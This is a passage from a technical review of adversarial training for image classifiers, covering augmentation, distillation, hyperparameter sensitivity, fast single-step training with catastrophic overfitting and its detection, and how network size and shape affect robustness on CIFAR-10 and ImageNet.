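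Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, seemed at first to add little. Rice and colleagues tested Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. At the end of training, Cutout gave 51.2% robust accuracy and mixup 50.9%, both below the 53.1% from early stopping.

Augmentation works much better with weight averaging. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another. Without averaging, CutMix reached about the same peak robust accuracy as ordinary random cropping but didn't decline afterwards. Averaging could therefore combine many equally good versions of the network that made different mistakes. With averaging in both cases, CutMix gave 3.1 points more robust accuracy than random cropping, while mixup gave 0.9 more.

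The gain from CutMix takes more computation, because robust accuracy kept rising throughout the run and there was no early peak to stop at. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, which took 2.5 hours on 32 TPU cores, compared with the hour and a half above for a network of the same size. For someone who can afford the longer run, this is probably the best remedy that needs no additional data. (Extra pictures can also remove the decline.)

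### Softer labels

Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability, typically 10% to 20%, from the correct class to the others. Pang and colleagues found that it improved robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. On a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.5% to 49.2% when the share was 20%. They recommend careful testing because label smoothing can cause gradient masking.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to match the output probabilities, or soft labels, of another network, the teacher. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. It adds at least one forward pass through the teacher to each training step, which requires a lot of extra computation if the teacher is much larger than the student.

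Whether distillation works can depend on the teacher. Lee and Chung tried five distillation methods with each of two robust teachers. One teacher was very confident on the hard training pictures, with an average entropy of 0.06, while the other was unsure, with an average of 1.88. (Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30.) With the confident teacher, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak, and they ended with 40.7% under AutoAttack. With the unsure teacher, it fell by 0.5 points, and they ended with 50.6%.

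Across a larger set of public models, teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to have students with lower AutoAttack accuracy. Lee and Chung therefore recommend choosing a teacher by its entropy on hard images. Finding these images requires training a single network with plain PGD and collecting the training images that it misclassifies at its peak. This extra adversarial training run makes most sense for someone who plans to train several students or already has such a network.

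### Sensitivity to ordinary settings

Settings that hardly affect clean accuracy can have a large effect on robustness. The most important in the tests by Pang and colleagues was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. They trained the same 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with three values that were all common in published work:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
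|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Lower weight decay made the network learn faster at first but overfit sooner. The effect of weight decay is large enough to distort comparisons between methods. For TRADES, changing only the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2 to 4 points under AutoAttack, which is more than the disputed difference between TRADES and plain training.

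The learning rate also affects robustness. Rice and colleagues found that the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 53.3% to 49.0% when the rate started at 0.5 instead of 0.1, and to 50.7% when it was cut to 0.05 instead of 0.01. The right rate also depends on the batch size. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch from 128 to 512 images on the 34-layer network, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%.

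Batch normalisation is a smaller concern. It rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch, and stores running averages of both for use at test time. If it stays in training mode during the attack, the intermediate adversarial examples also enter those averages. Switching to evaluation mode during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures and changed robust accuracy by at most about half a point.

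Results still vary between runs with identical settings. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.2 points in clean accuracy. An improvement of a few tenths of a point from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Runs that never converge

A strong attack can also prevent a network from learning anything useful. A CIFAR-10 network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every picture has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and no attack can increase it. If the radius is large or the network is small, predictions that depend on the picture may have a higher adversarial loss than this early in training, so the network ends up ignoring the picture. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in small networks, which gave every picture the same label after PGD training even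 though they learned well with ordinary training.

As a precaution, training can start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually. Pang and colleagues tried this over the first 10 to 20 epochs, up to a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack accuracy was between 48.2% and 48.5% with the gradual increase and 48.5% without it. The gradual increase is evidently unnecessary for a ResNet-18 at that radius, but it might help at a larger one.

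Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, probably need their own settings. Pang and colleagues compared only convolutional architectures, which worked best with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A ResNet-18 trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, reached 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.5% with SGD. Transformers also normally have no batch normalisation. If a transformer fails to converge with a recipe made for convolutional networks, the recipe is more likely to be the cause than the architecture, and a short trial at a small radius takes little compute and can check this.

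### Signs to watch for during a run

The most useful measurement is robust accuracy on held-out images, taken after every epoch. Gowal and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 images and trained two networks for each setting. Running a stronger attack on a few saved versions is also useful, since one of their networks, trained with MART, a method similar to TRADES, had 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.6% under their full set of attacks.

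| What the measurements show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy falls for several epochs on held-out pictures but rises on training pictures | Robust overfitting | Return to the best saved weights and stop |
| The peak comes well before the planned cut in the learning rate | Weight decay too low, or too many epochs at the current rate | Raise the weight decay or cut the rate earlier |
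| The loss stays near 2.30 with ten classes, or 6.91 with 1,000 | The network is ignoring the picture | Restart with a smaller radius and increase it gradually, or lower the learning rate |
| Accuracy is much higher under PGD than under an attack with a different loss | Gradient masking | Change the training loss or attack, and choose the weights using the stronger attack |
| Robust accuracy jumps by several points between epochs | Noisy training | Average the weights, and keep the best version |
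| Robust accuracy on training pictures collapses under an attack stronger than the one used in training | Catastrophic overfitting, a risk of single-step attacks | Return to weights from before the collapse and use more attack steps |

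## Cheaper attacks during training and their sudden failure

The attack takes up most of the computation in multi-step adversarial training, so most attempts to reduce this computation shorten the attack. This works, but a network trained against a single-step attack can lose all its robustness within one epoch, without any sign of it in the training loss.

### Three ways to shorten the attack

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced free adversarial training, which uses the same backward pass to compute the attack step and the weight update. An ordinary backward pass already carries the gradient down to the first layer, and continuing to the pixels adds almost no computation. But each pass provides only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time. Dividing the number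 of epochs by $m$ keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

Repeating batches reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, $m=2$ gave 91.5% clean accuracy and 33.9% accuracy under PGD-20, while $m=8$ gave 86.0% and 46.8%. Both accuracies were lower at $m=10$ than at $m=8$.

Fast adversarial training uses a single attack step from a random starting point. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, from random noise within the radius. They set the step to 1.25 times the radius and then clipped the result back inside it. A training step takes about as much compute as 5 forward passes.

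Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6.3 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original seven-step PGD recipe. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a short run in which the learning rate rises once and falls once. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the faster attack accounts for a factor of 2.8 in the total speedup of nearly 800.

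*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces ATTA, which saves each picture's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch. The weights change little between epochs, so an old perturbation still mostly works. After ten epochs of one step each, the accumulated perturbation raised the loss as much as an ordinary 12-step attack. Random crops and flips would misalign a saved perturbation, so ATTA reverses them before saving. Without this reversal, robust accuracy was 42.6% instead of 51.0%. ATTA also discards all perturbations every ten epochs, because the weights change too quickly early in training for the first perturbations to stay useful.

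The table compares each method with multi-step PGD on the same network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255.

| Training method | Network and hardware | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m=8$ | Wide ResNet 32-10, probably one Titan X | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% | PGD-20 |
| Seven-step PGD | Same | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD-20 |
| Fast | PreAct ResNet-18, one RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 83.8% | 46.1% | PGD-50, ten restarts |
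| Seven-step PGD, short schedule | Same | 69 | 82.5% | 50.7% | PGD-50, ten restarts |
| ATTA, one step | Wide ResNet 34-10, one RTX 2080 Ti | 134 | 85.7% | 51.0% | PGD-20 |
| Ten-step PGD | Same | 2,027 | 87.5% | 47.1% | PGD-20 |

(Jeddi and colleagues list the same time for PGD training, so their comparison was probably with this seven-step run.)

Wong and colleagues' claim that their method is as effective as PGD training holds only against the older PGD result. With the short schedule, PGD is 4.6 points more robust. Much of ATTA's time saving probably comes from its short run of 40 epochs, since plain one-step PGD training took 435 minutes on the same network. The short run may also have raised ATTA's robust accuracy by leaving less time for robust overfitting.

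On ImageNet at 4/255, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Fast training took 12 hours and reached 55.5% clean and 30.2% robust accuracy, while Free training took 52 hours and reached 60.4% and 31.1%.

### What the collapse looks like

Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at 8/255 with no random start. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and leaves the network robust on its training images.

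In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated this kind of run and saved the weights every 25 batches. The fall took about 75 batches, during which clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

### Why a single step misses the worst case

FGSM uses the gradient at one point, so it finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the radius. Let $g$ be the gradient at the picture $x$, let $p=\operatorname{sign}(g)$ be the direction of the attack, and let $t$ be the distance moved. Then

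$$L(x+tp) \approx L(x) + t\,\lVert g\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. If the last term is small, the loss keeps rising all the way to the edge of the radius. If it is large and negative, the loss peaks inside the radius and then falls.

Suppose the loss along this direction is $0.2+0.8t-0.1t^2$, with $t$ in units of 1/255. It peaks at 1.8 when $t=4$ and is back at 0.2 when $t=8$. A single step of 8/255 therefore lands on a point with the same loss as the clean image, and training on that point does not lower the peak at 4/255, which smaller steps would have found.

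*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network, which resisted a single step of 6/255 but did much worse against one of 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature through gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at a picture and at a random point within the radius. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

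Further training doesn't restore robustness, because the training loss is almost the same for the robust and the collapsed network. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust, averaged copy of the network to the collapsed one. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by about 70% of its starting value.

It is less clear what starts the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, but they couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks. Wei and colleagues report that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026)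 compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. That would fit the jump in FGSM accuracy, since the perturbation depends on the correct label and could reveal it.

### GradAlign and cheaper remedies

A random start lets training work at larger perturbation radii, but it does not prevent the eventual failure. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger radii.

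Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for low gradient alignment:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\,1-\cos\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise drawn uniformly from within the radius. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it pushes the network towards a loss surface where a single step is reliable. With GradAlign, a ResNet-18 didn't collapse even at 24/255 or 32/255.

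The penalty is computed from gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating through a backward pass. This made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. By the accounting used above, each training step takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes, the same as with six-step PGD.

Several remedies that need less computation change the perturbation instead, most simply by shortening the step. At a radius of 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% for Fast training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM also works well, although it adds noise from a range wider than the radius and skips the clipping. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) likewise found that adding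 noise to the images may be enough to prevent collapse without an alignment penalty.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on ResNet-18-sized networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each network trained for 100 epochs, and the figures are averages over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Time (minutes) | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Time (hours) |
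|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 2.3 |
| Free, adapted to 100 epochs | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 10.0 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 3.2 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 7.9 |

N-FGSM roughly matches GradAlign in a third of the time or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign is slower than multi-step PGD. LIET, which removes label information during training, comes within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in 37% of PGD's training time. Pan also co-developed LIET. Fast training is the least predictable method in the table, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10.

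The benchmark doesn't include ATTA, but it includes FGSM-PGI, which also reuses earlier perturbations. FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10 in 44 minutes. On Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM, so reusing perturbations can use a lot of memory on larger datasets.

### Is the collapse now preventable?

Training with cheaper attacks can mostly avoid sudden failure on CIFAR-10 with a small network and perturbations of 8/255, but a method that is safe there can fail on other data. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, N-FGSM ended with 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their own method, SORA, reached 35.5%.

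SORA uses gradients already computed during training to estimate how curved the loss is, and shortens the attack step when the curvature increases. On CIFAR-10 it used the longest allowed step for almost all of training, while on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step. Removing this adjustment lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented collapse on six datasets and four architectures, including vision transformers, with the same settings.

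Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when robustness falls. Without resets, the single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and they reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for multi-step PGD. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

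The evidence is weaker for large radii and large networks. Pan's results and the main comparisons of Teymourian and colleagues use a radius of 8/255, and the GradAlign results at 24/255 and 32/255 come from a ResNet-18. Training a large network with a single-step attack at a large radius is therefore still risky.

### When a single step is a sound choice

Single-step training is a good choice at small radii. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between methods up to 6/255. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, it collapsed after three epochs with a random start but not without one, though they didn't repeat these runs.

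At 8/255 on a well-studied dataset, N-FGSM or LIET is reasonable if someone monitors the run. For a larger radius or unfamiliar data, seven-step PGD is safer. It takes about 3.4 times as much computation as a single step, but a single-step run that collapses early may have to be repeated. Training can also begin with a single-step attack and switch to a multi-step attack later.

### Detecting a collapse

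Wong and colleagues test for collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch. Ten steps are safer, since Pan found that during one collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD was falling.

Testing 1,000 held-out pictures with PGD-10 adds about 8% to the computation of single-step training on CIFAR-10. A batch of 128 adds only about 1%, but its margin of error is nearly 9 points, so it can show a fall to zero but not the start of one. The start matters if the plan is to reset the weights. In Pan's healthy runs, PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Pan therefore set the alarm at a drop of 8 points. In one run, an alarm at 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while an alarm at 10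 points went off an epoch later and led to 7.9%.

PertAlign, a measure from Teymourian and colleagues, gives an earlier warning with almost no extra computation. It is the cosine between the gradient that produced the attack and the gradient at the attacked image, and the weight update already requires most of the computation for the second gradient. In their FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separated.

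When a check detects the collapse, researchers usually return to the last weights saved before it and continue training with a multi-step attack or a smaller step. Ending training at those weights instead can leave the network with low accuracy. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training before its collapse, the network had 71.1% clean and 38.9% robust accuracy, compared with 83.8% and 46.1% for a full run of Fast training.

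PGD-10 can also miss a collapse in robustness. One of Pan's runs kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images while its robustness on the test set disappeared. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the ELLE method averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. AutoAttack is therefore worth running on a few hundred images partway through training and on the full test set at the end.

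## Choosing the size and shape of the network

Every attack step runs through the whole network, so each step takes more compute in a larger network. Under adversarial training, increasing the network's size improves robustness with diminishing returns, and the arrangement of the layers can matter more than their total size.

### Size without adversarial training

Large models with ordinary training are easy to download, so it would be convenient if size alone made them robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* with 36 image classifiers. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests changed ImageNet pictures in six ways:

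- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles, similar to those in captchas
- semi-transparent grids of nested polygons
- cutting out the main object and pasting it onto a black or noisy background
- 19 corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity
- replacing photographs with paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same classes

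None of these attacks uses the model's gradients, and many make plainly visible changes. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 4 points for each doubling. The fitted line gives 42% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and 20% for a model with 1.1 billion. The best model, DINOv2-G, has about 1.1 billion parameters, but its rate was 10.3%, about half what the line gives for that size.

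Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

Data had a coefficient of −3.16 when fitted alone, so most of its apparent benefit probably came from model size. But the models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality, so enlarging a single model may not give the same improvement. Four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets had success rates from 18.5% to 27.1%, a difference as large as the effect of having 4.4 times as many parameters.

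Fine-tuning a network on a specific kind of image change can also help more than using a larger network. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs with polygon masks on half of its training images. Under a denser and more opaque mask, its accuracy on ten easy classes rose from 26.2% to 87.2%, slightly above that of a DINOv2 model with over three times as many parameters. The improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

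Against white-box PGD attacks at the usual radii, however, ordinary classifiers fall to about 0% accuracy, and making them larger doesn't prevent this. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, took a network whose filters had learned only from clean ImageNet pictures and adapted its normalisation layers to adversarial ones. It still had 0% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues did find that size helped ordinary networks, but only against one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) suggests that this is because larger networks have smaller gradients, which hinders attacks that rely on the gradient. The networks in that work remained vulnerable to the stronger CW attack.

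These results are compatible because a blur or a mask is the same for every model, while PGD searches for the combination of pixel changes that does the most damage to one particular network. Larger models are usually accurate on unusual pictures in general, so they usually do well on blurred or masked ones. In the linear model described earlier, a deliberate change to $n$ pixel values is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as random noise of the same size, or about 390 times for a 224 × 224 colour picture. A network can therefore become much better at handling random changes and still fail against deliberate ones.

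A large ordinary model is thus a reasonable defence against bad weather or poor cameras, but not against an attacker who has its weights. (Even the milder benefit may not extend to language models, where size does not consistently improve robustness.)

### Size under adversarial training

With adversarial training, a network can be too small to learn at all, like the ones mentioned earlier that gave every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates from their plotted results that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at 3 million.

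Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around those points, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Still, a larger network does not make up for a weak training attack. At large radii, networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD at any size.

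The networks people use for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are well past this threshold, and enlarging them brings smaller gains. Xie and Yuille adversarially trained ResNets of increasing depth on ImageNet. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same increase added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, where clean accuracy was 68.7%, 6.1 points higher than at 152 layers. Their robust accuracies are not comparable with the usual ImageNet figures, because the attack had a radius of 16/255 and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any mistake.

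On CIFAR-10, most work uses Wide ResNets. A WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and 10 times the basic width. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 and 52.9% with a WRN-34-20, which has about five times as many parameters. After adding TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function, they reached 56.9% with the WRN-34-20 and 57.2% with a WRN-70-16. This 0.3-point gain is only slightly larger than the variation between identical runs, and it required 267 million parameters instead of 186 million.

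Whether that computation would be better spent on more data is a separate question, and the answer depends on the total budget.

### A theoretical reason for size

Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, a model needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, about $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters, the theorem states that

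$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, or variation that the inputs cannot explain, and $\gamma$ is how far the training error falls below it. The symbol $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If $p$ equals $n$, the square root is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values. If $p$ equals $nd$, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10, the square root is 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters.

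The main idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random, either +1 or −1:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data. In high dimensions, and for the kind of data the theorem assumes, its output is close to its average on almost every input.
2. To fit the labels, the function must be near +1 on about half of the examples and near −1 on the rest, so it must be far from its average on many of them. The probability of this is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
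3. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
4. The probability that any of them fits is then at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The property in step 1 is called isoperimetry. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. It's unclear how well photographs fit this description. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the lower bounds that need no isoperimetry grows as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so this bound is very weak.

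The limit on parameter size in step 3 is also essential. Without it, a single parameter could encode a choice from an enormous list of functions, so the number of parameters would not limit how many functions the network could represent. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that encodes functions this way.

The theorem also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model's training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could prevent such a close fit. Since the most robust networks usually come from early stopping, the theorem may not apply to them. Nearly the same bound holds for a small network trained to copy a large one, so distillation does not avoid it.

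Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one. A WRN-34-20 has more than 154 million parameters, but with ordinary training it would still fail under PGD. The theorem also concerns training error, while robust accuracy is measured on new pictures. To show that about $nd$ parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each one. It fits the training data smoothly but outputs zero on any picture far from all the stored ones, so it would be useless as a classifier. Finally, the theorem measures distance with the Euclidean norm, while most experiments use $\ell_\infty$.

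Bubeck and Sellke also compare the theorem with real datasets, a comparison they call highly speculative. Because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, they replace $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. This gives 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST, not far from the range where the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust. For ImageNet it gives 10 billion to 100 billion, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small.

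I would not plan a budget around the ImageNet figure.

The parameter estimate is based on the full collection of 14 million pictures. Using the usual training set of 1.28 million would lower it about tenfold. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give only 51 million parameters, fewer than many existing networks have.

The theorem gives little guidance on shape, so the evidence has to come from experiments. One version of the bound implies an advantage for depth over width, but that advantage almost disappears if the layers' weights don't grow too large during training.

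### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

A network classifies a picture robustly if its answer is correct and no allowed change to the picture alters that answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately. They call the second perturbation stability, which is the share of pictures whose answer stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, first with the usual penalty weight of 6 and then with larger weights. They measured robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack.

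| Width | Clean accuracy, weight 6 | Stability, weight 6 | Robust accuracy, weight 6 | Best weight | Robust accuracy, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At a fixed weight, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and increasing the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robustness. When each network used its best weight, the widest performed best. Many researchers choose the weight on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which understates how well the large one can perform.

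Wu and colleagues also argue theoretically that the input gradient can grow with the square root of the network's width. This is an upper limit and applies only to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it doesn't prove that wider networks must be less stable. But they did measure larger gradients in wider networks during training.

The benefit of a stronger penalty is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Raising the penalty weight from 6 to 18 on the widest network added about 2 points under PGD, but only 0.6 under the CW attack and 1.4 under FAB.

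Tuning the penalty's weight directly on a large network is slow. Six trials at width 10 took 192 hours on a V100. Wu and colleagues instead tuned the weight on a very thin network, recorded the ratio between that network's clean loss and its penalty, and adjusted the weight while training the wide network to keep the same ratio. This took 50 hours, including the tuning, and gave the same robust accuracy as the six trials.

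### Deep, narrow networks at equal computation

For the same amount of computation, it's usually better to add layers than to widen them. Gowal and colleagues compared a WRN-46-15 with a WRN-28-20, both of which took about five hours to train. The deeper network, the WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust, and 0.66 points more robust when both used extra data.

In the most thorough study of shape, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks. A Wide ResNet has three stages, each made of several blocks of layers. The researchers tried 343 ways of setting the number of blocks in each stage and 512 ways of setting the widths. Robust accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.56 with depth but only 0.22 with width. In the best networks, the last stage had half as many blocks as each of the others and was about half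 as wide.

Shrinking the last stage saves a lot of parameters. In a standard Wide ResNet, each stage has twice as many filters as the one before and works on a feature map with a quarter as many positions. The three stages therefore need about the same computation, but the last one holds roughly three quarters of the parameters.

Huang and colleagues then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed number of FLOPs. Robust accuracy peaked when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three width factors was about 7 to 3, and fell quickly beyond that. A WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, a ratio of 2 to 5, so it is much wider and shallower than the optimum. The RobustResNets in the table use the 7-to-3 ratio and a redesigned block. All the networks were trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

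| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per picture (billions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 85.2% | 52.6% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 85.5% | 54.4% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 | 19.9 | 86.8% | 55.8% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.1% | 56.3% |

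Among the standard networks, using 7.5 times as much computation added only 1.1 points. If they all used the same penalty weight, the widest could have done somewhat better, judging by the results of Wu and colleagues. Changing the design added 2.8 points at the smallest size with no extra computation. Huang and colleagues credit about 3 points to the new block and about 2 to the new proportions, but these gains must overlap, since together they added at most 3.5 points in the table.

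Design choices that help in ordinary training don't always help in adversarial training. Squeeze-and-excitation, a component that rescales a network's channels and usually improves clean accuracy, lowered robust accuracy by about half a point in its standard form but raised it by about 1 point with an added skip connection. Smooth activation functions are less predictable. Gowal and colleagues gained about 1 point from SiLU, while Huang and colleagues found that it mostly helped only with a more advanced training recipe.

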